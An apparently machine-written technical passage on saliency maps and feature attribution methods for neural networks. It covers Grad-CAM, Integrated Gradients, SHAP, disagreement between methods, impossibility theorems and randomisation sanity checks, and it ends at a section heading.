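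*Guided backpropagation* changes how the gradient passes back through each ReLU. The ordinary gradient passes only through active units. Guided backpropagation also sets every negative value to zero, which gives much cleaner pictures. But as Wang and colleagues note, it can't identify negative influences on the output. In the two-input network, it misses positive ones as well. At (0.3, 0.2), raising either input raises the output, so the gradient is (1, 1). But the inputs act by shrinking a hidden value that the network subtracts, so the signal that reaches the ReLU on the backward pass is −1. Guided backpropagation sets this signal to zero and gives (0, 0) for every pair of input values. It is hard to say what its values measure, and in later tests its maps hardly changed when researchers randomised the network's parameters.

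*Grad-CAM* works on a layer inside the network, usually the last convolutional layer. Such a layer consists of many grids of numbers, called *channels*, and each channel records how strongly some pattern is present at each place in the image. Grad-CAM first computes the gradient of the category's score with respect to every number in every channel. It averages these gradients over all places in channel k to get one weight αₖ for the channel, and then combines the channels Aₖ:

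ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

The ReLU sets negative totals to zero. In VGG-16, the resulting map has only 14 × 14 values. The software enlarges it to the size of the photograph, so each value covers a square of 16 × 16 pixels. This enlargement produces the smooth outline of the highlighted area. The inner channels used to compute the map are coarse, but *Introduction to Computer Vision* says they tend to carry more information about the category than single pixels do.

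Averaging the gradients can put the highlight in the wrong place. Suppose a channel has the value 5 at both a dog and a book, and the gradient is 1 at the dog and 0 at the book. If these were the only two places, the channel's weight would be 0.5 and the map would show 2.5 at both, even though a small change in the channel at the book would not affect the score. A variant called HiResCAM multiplies each value by the gradient at the same place, which gives 5 at the dog and 0 at the book. Averaging may be why Grad-CAM highlighted the area around the book in Molnar's picture, but we can't tell from the picture alone.

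### What one number per feature leaves out

An attribution doesn't show how features interact. The product x1·x2 and the average (x1 + x2)/2 are both 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0), and Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give (1/2, 1/2) for both functions. But setting x1 to 0 lowers the product to 0 and the average only to 1/2. Some methods also assign a number to each pair of features, but VGG-16's 150,528 input colour values form more than 11 billion pairs.

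An attribution also provides little information about other inputs. A gradient describes the model only near the input, and Integrated Gradients depends only on the points along one line. Sarpong and Commey report that published studies have claimed that increasing a feature by one unit would change the prediction by that feature's attribution. None of the standard methods supports this claim without strong extra assumptions.

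Simonyan and colleagues approximate the score by a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Gradient maps such as theirs show only the weights. In the two-input network at (2, 1), both weights are 0 and the constant, 1, is the entire output, so the map is blank. The constant is 0 below the cap, so a reader cannot treat it as a fixed starting value. The FullGrad method adds the contributions of the constants in every layer to the map, so that the total equals the output.

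Most obviously, a saliency map shows which part of an image mattered to a prediction but not what about that part mattered. A bright patch on the wing of an indigo bunting might mean that the network responded to the blue colour, the shape of the wing or the texture of the feathers. Simonyan and colleagues accordingly describe their maps as showing the "spatial support" of a category. Their method also keeps only the largest of the three colour gradients, which discards information about which colour mattered.

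### From numbers to picture

Turning an attribution into a picture loses more information, and the choices involved often don't appear in the caption. Many maps show absolute values, so a pixel that raised the greyhound score by 0.6 is as bright as one that lowered it by 0.6. A diverging colour scale, such as red for positive values and blue for negative ones, keeps the sign.

Ignoring the sign can hide large changes in a saliency map. When Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned weights in a network's upper layers with random ones, the signs in the Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input maps changed so much that the signed rankings of the pixels before and after were almost unrelated. But the rankings by absolute value were still similar, and the bird in the photograph remained visible in the maps. A viewer could easily miss that most of what the network had learned was gone.

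*Normalising* divides all the numbers by the largest one so that they fit the colour scale. The attributions (0.02, 0.01) and (20, 10) then give the same picture. If Integrated Gradients explains a rise of 10 in the score for one photograph and a rise of 0.1 for another, the brightest pixel looks the same in both maps. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that normalised maps can't show completeness, but argue that this doesn't affect how people perceive them. That may be true, but viewers still can't compare brightness between maps of different photographs. If a map consists only of tiny rounding errors, normalising also stretches them to full contrast.

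*Clipping* replaces every number above a limit with that limit. Take four pixels with attributions of 100, 3, 2 and 1. Without clipping, the last three are almost black. With a limit of 3, those three are easy to see, but the first pixel looks the same as the second, although its attribution is 33 times as large. Both pictures come from the same numbers, so Sarpong and Commey want studies to report every step of this kind, including smoothing, thresholds and changes of colour.

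### How much the methods disagree on real models

The five methods gave three different results for a network with two inputs. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often this happens with real data. They compared LIME, KernelSHAP, gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad on models that classify criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. They first asked 25 data scientists what counts as disagreement. Almost all said the raw numbers from different methods are not comparable, but that the methods should agree on which features matter most, in what order and with which sign. Twenty-one of the 25 had often run into disagreements in their work.

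Krishna and colleagues ranked the pixels in each of 1,449 photographs using several gradient-based methods, then computed the *rank correlation* between methods, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, and other pairs of gradient-based methods also disagreed strongly. LIME and KernelSHAP, which were applied to regions instead of pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.90. The researchers suggest that disagreement may depend on how finely the image is divided. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because LIME and KernelSHAP are also much more similar to each other as methods. Both fit a weighted sum to the model's outputs for partly hidden images.

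One study of saliency methods on news articles compared the 11 words that each method ranked as most important. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of these words had the same position in both rankings. Requiring the same position is a strict standard, and the overlap was larger when order didn't count. Gradient and gradient times input, for example, shared 61% of their top words.

On the data on defendants, which had only seven features, the methods formed two groups. Gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but the two groups disagreed with each other. Their formulas may explain this, since the first two methods measure sensitivity, while the other two multiply a gradient by the feature's value or by its distance from the baseline.

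Two methods can give a feature opposite signs without either being wrong. One data scientist told Krishna and colleagues about a loan denial in which one explanation gave bankruptcy a positive contribution and another a negative one, and called this "a clear disagreement". Both signs can be correct if, for example, the score is 3x − x² and x = 2. Setting x to 0 would lower the score by 2, so occlusion gives +2. Increasing x slightly would also lower the score, so the gradient is negative (−1).

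Sarpong and Commey trace such disagreements to five choices that users rarely see:

- what it means for a feature to be absent, as in the example of monthly income
- which baseline to compare the input with
- which path to follow from the baseline to the input
- which altered inputs count as nearby, which matters for LIME and occlusion
- which quantity to preserve when passing the score backwards through the layers, which matters for methods such as DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar and colleagues' paper

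They conclude that when two methods make different choices, their disagreement "reflects the choices, not the model". This is right for the two-input network, in the sense that no method made an error, but it is too strong as a general rule. In a linear model, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with the same baseline all give wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). If they disagree about a prediction, and the calculations are precise enough, the model can't be linear between the baseline and the input, so the disagreement carries some information about the model. Krishna and colleagues' results fit this, since the methods disagreed at least as much on neural networks as on logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model.

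In practice, few people resolve disagreements by working out which question they need to answer. Krishna and colleagues showed another 25 people pairs of explanations for predictions about defendants. For each pair of methods, the researchers picked the defendant on whom the two rankings agreed most, but in 68% of responses, participants still judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When participants chose one explanation over the other, about a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent its paper was, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. Of the fourteen participants who had met such disagreements in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two said they would try to measure how faithful each explanation was.

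## What a saliency map can prove about the model

Even a correctly computed map can leave a question about the model open, because different models can have the same map. Here are two models that take two yes-or-no features, each recorded as 1 or 0:

| Input (x1, x2) | Output of model A | Output of model B |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 0) | 4 | 2 |
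| Average of all four | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Shapley values at (1, 1) | 0 and −0.5 | 0 and −0.5 |

The Shapley values in the table are calculated with each absent feature equally likely to be 0 or 1. In model A, adding x1 first lowers the average output from 1.5 to 1, and adding it second raises the average from 0.5 to 1. The two effects cancel, so x1 gets 0. Model B doesn't use x1, so x1 gets 0 there too.

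At (1, 1), changing x1 alone would change model A's output, but changing x2 alone would not. The reverse is true in model B. The Shapley values don't show which feature has this effect, and a reader who takes 0 to mean "made no difference" is right about B and wrong about A. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describes similar cases, including several small models in which fixing one feature is enough to guarantee the prediction, yet that feature gets a SHAP score of 0.

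### The reader's question as a hypothesis test

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), which the journal PNAS published in 2024, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues turned this difficulty into a theorem. They treat the reader's question as a choice between two hypotheses about the model, such as "changing x1 alone makes no difference" and "changing x1 alone changes the output". The reader sees the attribution and applies some rule to it, which may involve chance, to choose a hypothesis. Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

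- *Sensitivity* is the probability of choosing the second hypothesis when it is true, for the model on which the rule does worst.
- *Specificity* is the probability of choosing the first hypothesis when it is true, again for the worst model.

Someone who ignores the attribution and picks the second hypothesis 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The two add up to 1, as they do for random guessing at any percentage. No rule for reading Shapley values can beat that total if models A and B are both possible. A and B have the same Shapley values, so the rule picks the second hypothesis with the same probability q for both. Its sensitivity is then at most q and its specificity at most 1 − q.

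The same framework covers questions that people use attributions to answer in practice. One is whether a model relies on a *spurious feature*, such as a hospital's marking on an X-ray. Another is *recourse*, or what a rejected applicant could change to be accepted.

### Why completeness and linearity leave the question open

The theorem applies to attribution methods with two properties. Completeness means, as before, that the attributions add up to the output minus the baseline's output (or minus the average output, if there are many baselines). *Linearity* means that when a model is the sum of simpler models, its attributions are the sums of theirs. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. If a model applies a separate function to each feature and adds the results, both methods give feature i the amount

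gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(x′ᵢ)

where gᵢ is the feature's own function, xᵢ its value in the input and x′ᵢ its value in the baseline. Only the two endpoints appear in this formula.

Bilodeau and colleagues make two assumptions. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood of the input that the question is about. And the class of possible models must be rich enough that a model's behaviour inside this neighbourhood doesn't settle its behaviour outside, which neural networks easily satisfy. Under these assumptions, for any rule that uses only the attribution,

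sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

An example with one feature shows why. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0, and suppose the reader wants to know whether raising the feature slightly would raise or lower the output. Model C returns x. Model D rises steadily from 0 to 1.1 as x goes from 0 to 0.9, then falls with a slope of −1. Both return 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so both get an attribution of 1. But raising x to 1.1 raises C's output to 1.1 and lowers D's to 0.9. The proof works in much the same way with more features. It keeps the behaviour each hypothesis requires near the input, and changes the model between there and the baseline until the attributions match.

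The theorem limits what a reader can infer from a method that satisfies both completeness and linearity. It doesn't rule out such methods, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients are two examples. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) misreports the theorem as a proof that the two properties "cannot coexist".

This doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because it lacks completeness and doesn't depend on the baseline. At the input, the gradient is +1 for C and −1 for D, which is correct by definition for infinitesimally small changes. It isn't guaranteed to be correct for changes of any fixed size, as the capped two-input network showed. Sarpong and Commey trace failures of attribution generally to questions that a method was not designed to answer, and using the gradient to predict the effect of fixed-size changes is a clear example.

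### Asking the model directly

Running the model once at x = 1.1 distinguishes C from D. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly on inputs chosen to answer it, and they prove a guarantee for this approach. The rarer the behaviour, the more runs it takes. If 5% of the inputs in a neighbourhood would reverse a decision, the probability that 100 random queries miss all of them is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If only one input in a million would, 100 queries would almost certainly miss them all.

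Direct queries need not take more computation than a saliency map, since Integrated Gradients computes many gradients for a single map. But they require access to the model, which a rejected applicant usually lacks. They also require a question, and someone who has no idea yet what a model might be relying on can't write down two hypotheses to test. A map may well suggest some.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on neural networks trained on eight datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were often little better than random guessing for inferring how the networks behaved. Simply evaluating a network repeatedly could work better than using more complicated attribution methods.

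### Does the worst case matter?

One objection is that sensitivity and specificity are worst cases over a rich class of models, so one perverse model is enough to ruin them, and people may never train a model like D. D has only two linear pieces, yet *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reads the theorem as a result about complex functions with many linear pieces, and finds it unsurprising that a linear description fails on a highly nonlinear model. *Sum-of-Parts* also proves that ordinary attributions fail on some extremely simple functions, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

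Bilodeau and colleagues also have an average-case result, in which the models are not chosen to mislead the reader. A small calculation shows how a method can fail on average. Suppose a model's slope near the input is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and holds for the last tenth of the way from the baseline. Over the rest of the way, the output changes by a normally distributed random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The attribution is the sum of both parts, ±0.1 plus the random amount. Someone who guesses the slope's sign from the attribution's sign is right 54% of the time. If the standard deviation were 0.05, they would be right 98% of the time.

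So the reply succeeds only for models that change little between the baseline and the neighbourhood of the input. A photograph and a black image are far apart, so a classifier's score can rise and fall considerably between them. Together with the experiments, this suggests that the theorem describes a practical problem, though its severity will vary from network to network.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, work out what a reader must already know about a model for an explanation of it to be informative. They call an explanation *informative* if it rules out some pattern of outputs on other inputs that the prediction alone leaves possible. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, even when there is a limit on how steep the function can be. They become informative if there is also a limit on how fast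 the gradient can change. For example, if the gradient is 2 and can change by at most 10 per unit, then raising the feature by 0.1 must raise the output by between 0.15 and 0.25. Without that second limit, the function could start to fall immediately after the point where the gradient was measured.

SHAP is also uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth and informative once the depth is limited. It is uninformative even for sums of one-feature functions built from trees of unlimited depth, where it reports each feature's contribution exactly. Those contributions are correct, but nothing certain can be inferred from them about the output for any other typical input. Collecting explanations for any finite number of inputs doesn't help either.

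These results set a strict standard, because a reader may rule out only what is impossible, not what is improbable. Günther and colleagues leave the probabilistic version to later work, consider only tabular data, and accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful for debugging. They recommend publishing a limit on the model's complexity along with the explanation. That is sensible, but for a large network someone would first have to find a limit tight enough to be useful.

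The shape of the function also affects how easily someone can tamper with a map. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) showed that maps can change substantially while the classification stays the same and the network's confidence barely changes. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that maps were more stable in networks trained to be smoother. A map from a company defending its own model is therefore weak evidence unless someone else can recompute it, and even then it could come from an altered input.

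### One number too few

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, show that no saliency map can in general have both of two properties people want. The first, which completeness is meant to ensure, is that one can recover the output from the map and the input. The second, which they call *weak dependence* on the input, is that the map stays the same wherever the same local linear form applies, since the network does the same arithmetic there. Integrated Gradients has the first property, and the gradient has the second.

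The reason is a matter of counting. A local linear form with D inputs has D weights and one constant, while a map has only D numbers. The models x1 + x2 and x1 + x2 + 5 have the same weights, so a map of the weights can't give the output of both. (One could pack two numbers into one by interleaving their digits, but nobody could read the result as a picture.)

The example for Integrated Gradients uses the baseline (0, 0) and a function that equals x1 + 3·x2 when both inputs are at most 1, and 3·x1 + x2 when both are above 1.

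| Input | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Larger attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 1) | (2.5, 3.5) | x2 |
| (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (4, 4) | neither |
| (4, 4) | (3, 1) | (10, 6) | x1 |

The same formula applies at all three points, and the output is always three times as sensitive to x1 as to x2. The feature that Integrated Gradients ranks first still changes between points, because the method also counts the gradients along the path from the baseline. Srinivas and Fleuret call this counterintuitive, but it is only counterintuitive to a reader who expects the scores to measure sensitivity.

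FullGrad avoids the conflict by also listing the contribution of every constant inside the network. At (2, 1), the capped network's two inputs and hidden constant each get 0, and its output constant gets 1. This list satisfies both requirements, but for a deep network it is very long. To draw it as one picture, FullGrad takes absolute values, rescales them and adds up the layers. The picture is easier to interpret than the list, but the network's output can no longer be recovered from it.

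### Correlated features and retrained models

Caraker and colleagues study how retraining a model from a different random starting point affects a ranking of its features. These rankings are usually of overall importance, for example the average size of a feature's SHAP values over many inputs. The researchers prove that if features are correlated, no ranking can be *faithful*, *stable* and *complete* at once. A faithful ranking places one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do, a stable ranking is the same for every retrained model, and a complete ranking orders every pair of features without ties. This sense of "complete" has nothing to do with attributions adding up.

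The proof takes four lines. Suppose that one training run produces a credit model that attributes more to income than to the ratio of debt to income, and another run produces a model that does the reverse. A ranking without ties must put one feature first, say income. Stability requires the same order for the second model, but faithfulness to that model requires the opposite. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The Lean theorem assumes that both kinds of model can arise. The paper argues separately that they will when training is random and the two features are correlated and equally useful.

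Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, 37% of the 435 feature pairs were unstable when each model had its own test data, and 23% when all the models shared test data. Some of the measured instability therefore came from the test data rather than from retraining.

Even so, an attribution can be correct about the model it explains. If one model scores applicants by income alone and another by debt ratio alone, in a population where the two almost always go together, their predictions agree for nearly everyone. A ranking that puts income first for one model and debt ratio first for the other is still correct both times. Caraker and colleagues accept that SHAP correctly computes the Shapley values of each model, but they also warn that an audit for discrimination can depend on the random seed, "not on the model's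 actual reliance on the protected attribute". This is misleading, because a different seed gives a different model, which may rely on that attribute to a different degree, so two auditors who examine two such models can disagree and both be right.

The distinction matters for the proposed remedy, which is to average the attributions of 25 or more retrained models and report ties. Averaging is reasonable for a researcher who wants to know which measurements are useful for detecting cancer. But for a customer turned down by one particular model, it mixes in at least 24 models that weren't used in the decision. Caraker and colleagues suggest telling such a customer that income and the debt ratio were jointly the main factors. That explanation is stable across retrainings, but it is false if the model that made the decision used only income.

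Maps for single inputs also vary between retrained models. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) trained ten networks from different random starting points for each of nine electrocardiogram diagnoses, and compared the maps that twelve methods produced. For most methods, the average correlation between the maps of retrained networks was between 0.41 and 0.65. The lowest was 0.29, for Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM, and the highest was 0.82, for SmoothGrad. Arends and colleagues count this variation against the methods, but some of it may accurately reflect differences between the networks, because networks that classify heartbeats equally well can rely on different parts of the signal. The correlations alone can't distinguish these two possibilities.

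## Testing a map by changing the model

Researchers can test a saliency map without knowing what the correct map looks like. They make a map with the trained network, erase what the network learned by replacing its parameters with random numbers, and make a second map of the same photograph. If the two maps are the same, the first can't be showing what the network learned.

The gradient of a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the map. An *edge detector*, a standard program that marks sharp changes of brightness in an image, does not use the network, so changing the network has no effect on its output. Yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its pictures look strikingly like some saliency maps. A viewer who expects a network to recognise birds by their outline could easily mistake an edge detector's picture of a bird for an explanation of the network's prediction.

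### Randomising the parameters

Adebayo and colleagues ran the test mainly on Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs. One version, *cascading* randomisation, had 17 stages and started at the output. The first stage replaced the parameters that produce the category scores with random values, the next also replaced the block of layers below, and so on until no learned parameters remained. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest as trained, to see which layers a map depends on. They also tested smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

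They compared the maps by eye and with four measures:

- the rank correlation between the two maps' pixels, using the signs of the attributions
- the same rank correlation without the signs
- *SSIM*, an index that compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images in small windows
- *HOG similarity*, the correlation between records of which way the edges run in each block of the two maps

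Gradient maps of 50 photographs were compared with random noise to check that a high value is meaningful. All four averages were within 0.002 of zero.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed as the learned parameters were randomised. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Their maps hardly changed at any stage of the randomisation, or when any single layer was randomised on its own. One network estimated a child's age from a bone X-ray. Its guided backpropagation map after training was virtually indistinguishable from the map of a network with completely random parameters, so a radiologist couldn't have told from the map whether the network had been trained.

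Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the gradient did, because its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals, by SSIM, as those of the two methods that failed. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results, as mentioned earlier: the bird stays visible, but the signed rank correlation falls to about zero.

### Shuffling the labels

A network with random parameters does nothing useful, so Adebayo and colleagues also tested networks trained on images with shuffled labels, where a picture of a 7 might be labelled 2. They trained each network until it got more than 95% of these labels right. A network can do this only by memorising the images, and it does no better than guessing on new ones. The researchers then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a map explains how a network connects CT scans with diagnoses, it should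 change when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses.

The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps broke up into disconnected patches. The guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still gave positive values to most of the digit. In the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, many signs flipped, but the digit stayed easy to see. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

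### Why some maps resemble edge detection

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a *filter*, over the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3 × 3 filter that applies ReLU to each sum and adds up the results. The gradient at pixel p is

Σ aᵤ · wᵤₚ

where the sum runs over the nine positions u at which the filter covers the pixel. The number aᵤ is 1 if the unit at that position is active and 0 otherwise, and wᵤₚ is the weight that the filter applies to the pixel there. In an evenly coloured area, all units receive the same input, so they are all active or all inactive and the gradient is the same everywhere. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes, and so does the gradient.

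A gradient map can mark an edge even when the filter's weights are arbitrary and nothing has been learned. For example, if a row of pixels has the values 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5 and a filter multiplies each pixel by −2 and adds the next one, the sums are −2, −2, 1, −5 and −5. Only the unit at the edge has a positive sum, so only that unit is active. The gradient is then 0, 0, −2, 1, 0, 0, which is nonzero only at the two pixels on either side of the edge.

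Adebayo and colleagues suggest only tentatively that the same principle applies to deeper networks. It can't be the full explanation, because the gradient passes the test on Inception v3. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explain why guided backpropagation behaves differently. They consider a network with one convolutional layer, many random filters and random output weights.

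Suppose a patch of the image has two pixels, with values (1, 0), and each filter weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A filter is active on this patch if its first weight is positive. Among the active filters, the first weight averages about 0.8, and the second averages 0 because it is positive as often as negative. The average active filter is therefore about (0.8, 0), which points in the same direction as the patch, and the same is true for any other patch.

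The ordinary gradient multiplies each active filter by its output weight. These weights are negative half the time, so the filters cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation sets the negative signals to zero, so the filters add up to a copy of the patch instead of cancelling. Repeating this across the image approximately redraws the photograph. In the single-filter network of Adebayo and colleagues, every output weight is 1, so nothing cancels and even the ordinary gradient shows edges.

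The copying works well because filters are small. For a filter with 27 weights (3 × 3 pixels in three colours), Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters are enough for a close copy. A network in which each hidden unit takes the whole image as input produced a worse picture with 70,000 hidden units than a convolutional network did with 64 filters.

Training changes which patches survive, because trained filters respond to edges and other patterns. Plain patches tend to drop out, so guided backpropagation recovers only part of the photograph. Nie and colleagues found that guided backpropagation gave almost the same map for different categories in a trained VGG-16, although to a viewer the map looks as if the network were responding mainly to the object. When they altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as "busby", a fur hat, the gradient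 map changed a great deal but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

### When the picture fails but the numbers pass

In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, objected to how an earlier paper by Adebayo's group had compared the method's maps. That paper had reported a rank correlation of nearly 1 between maps for handwritten digits. Nearly 80% of a typical digit image is black, and with a black baseline every black pixel gets an attribution of 0 whatever the network computes. If the signs of the attributions are ignored, these pixels tie for last place in both maps, which raises the correlation. Two lists of otherwise random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if they have zeros in the same half of their positions.

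When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation ignoring signs dropped to about 0.4. Multiplying the same digit by two different sets of random numbers gives two maps with a similar correlation, 0.42, so the remaining similarity comes from the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) in the formula, which is the same for every network. When they kept the signs and all the pixels, the correlation fell to 0.

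Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, tested this explanation by removing the factor. On an Inception network, the SSIM between the original and randomised maps fell by almost half, and the maps soon looked random. On BERT, a language model tested on judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, Integrated Gradients changed completely under randomisation, with or without the factor. BERT represents each token as a long list of numbers, and the method adds up the attributions over that list. Positive and negative values largely cancel, so the input has little effect on the total.

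These results show that Integrated Gradients depends on the model's parameters. The signed attributions a researcher would work with pass the test, but the usual heatmap a doctor would look at shows their absolute values and fails it. Sundararajan and Taly accept that careless visualizations lose information, and they say they have not shown that attributions are trustworthy.

### Does the verdict depend on the task?

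Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the original test used the wrong images. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a correct map highlights the digit, and a map of a random network might too. The two maps may therefore look alike because of the image, not because the method ignores the network. The same could apply to photographs with one object in the centre.

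They therefore designed tasks that require a trained network to rely on other parts of the image. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect which digits were incomplete. The guided backpropagation maps of this network clearly differed from those of a random network. In another, each image combined two photographs, for example an espresso next to a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso in the trained network's map, but both photographs in an untrained network's map. Guided backpropagation and the gradient both passed the test on all the new tasks.

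This refutes the strong claim that guided backpropagation never depends on what a network has learned. The result fits the theory of Nie and colleagues, since training determines which patches the network filters out. However, the original failure still matters for the kind of image on which it occurred. A method that would respond to training on some other task doesn't help a user find out whether a bone-age network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods if both can pass it, which seems right.

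The test result also depends on the network. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied four methods to three networks that locate objects in photographs. They rated how the maps changed after randomisation. For one network, EfficientDet-D0, guided backpropagation scored as well as Integrated Gradients. That network contains no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation has nothing to modify and acts much like the plain gradient. On an older network, Faster R-CNN, guided backpropagation scored much worse than Integrated Gradients, partly because its maps contained a checkerboard pattern. The maps had high SSIM because they shared this pattern, even when it had moved.

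### What randomisation leaves in place

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) starts from a disagreement between two tests. Guided backpropagation fails the randomization test, on which the gradient and Integrated Gradients do better. But when Binder, Weber and colleagues covered the patches that each method ranked highest with blurred copies, the patches chosen by guided backpropagation mattered more to the output than those chosen by the other two methods.

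The similarity measures give noisy maps better scores. SSIM is low when two maps are uncorrelated, and random noise is uncorrelated with everything, so a program that drew fresh noise for every map would get an almost perfect score. Gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which improves their score whether or not they are accurate.

Cascading randomisation also leaves part of the network intact until the last stage. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so an accurate map must leave the lake dark before and after the upper layers are randomised. Strong signals also tend to survive randomisation. If one channel is ten times as strong as another and both get random weights from the same normal distribution with mean 0, the weaker one contributes more to the next sum only about 6% of the time. Some networks also have *skip connections*,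 which carry values past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, the map barely changed, which was correct because the output scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones.

These arguments show that a map isn't worse just because it changes less. But they defend guided backpropagation less well, because its maps stayed almost the same even when all the layers were random. Binder and colleagues don't dispute the basic idea of the test, but they recommend using it only to decide whether randomisation affects a map, not to rank the methods that pass.

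Researchers still use the test routinely in 2026, often with changes that address these objections. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism and reports rank correlation and HOG similarity. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) also reports the randomised model's accuracy. For a bird species classifier, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 1.5% and the rank correlation between explanations fell from 1 to 0, so the model's behaviour had changed along with its explanations.

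*qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows how much the choice of measure matters. After randomisation, one kind of map had a *cosine similarity* of 0.963 with the original map, where 1 means that two maps are proportional. But the top tenth of locations in the two maps overlapped by 10.9%, and chance alone would give 10%. Two maps without negative values can have a high cosine similarity even if they rank the locations differently. For example, the maps (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) rank the locations in opposite orders but have a cosine similarity of 0.99.

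A fixed threshold for "similar" is therefore hard to justify, and a control is better. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which applies Integrated Gradients to a model of the Earth system, randomised the model with five different seeds and compared the random models' maps with one another. These maps were always more similar to one another than to the trained model's maps, so training had affected the trained model's maps.

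It can still be unclear why a method fails this test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 and found that maps from a method called SplitLRP still had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. The method may ignore those layers, or it may correctly show what the intact lower layers still respond to. Randomising the lower layers as well would help distinguish these two explanations.

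### Telling working models apart

In practice, people need explanations to tell apart models that all work, since nobody is likely to deploy a network with random parameters. For example, they may need to find out which of several equally accurate credit models relies on gender. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) study this problem for data in tables, not images, in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*. A *Rashomon set* is a set of models that perform about equally well. They argue that explanations should differ when two such models work differently on real data, and should agree when the models differ only on unrealistic inputs.

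Their experiment uses models designed to make LIME and SHAP give false explanations. Each model bases its decisions about real people on a protected feature, either gender or race. But many of the altered inputs that LIME and SHAP use are unrealistic, and the model uses a harmless feature for those, so the explanation names the harmless feature. The researchers wrote correct and false explanations for ten such cases and checked whether tests of explanation quality gave the correct one a higher score.

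Two of the tests change an input's features and measure how much the output changes. The test that changes the features an explanation ranks as important failed in three of the ten cases, and the test that changes the unimportant features failed in seven. Both failed in much the same way as LIME and SHAP, because they also run the model on altered inputs. The researchers' own test, AXE, failed in none. It takes the features that an explanation ranks highest, finds the real people who are most similar in those features, and checks whether the model's decisions about them predict the decision being explained. In one criminal justice case, these predictions were correct 97% of the time for the protected feature and 76% for the harmless one.

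AXE can detect this deception, but it can't show which features a model used. It takes only the data, the model's decisions and the explanation as input, so if two models make the same decisions on that data, the same explanation gets the same score for both. For example, if one loan model used annual income and another used monthly income, but they made the same decisions, an explanation naming annual income as the most important feature would score equally well for both, although it is false for the second. Jacovi and Goldberg found the same weakness in other tests. Rawal and colleagues say that AXE distinguishes models that make different predictions, which is a narrower claim than their paper's title suggests.

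### What a pass and a fail establish

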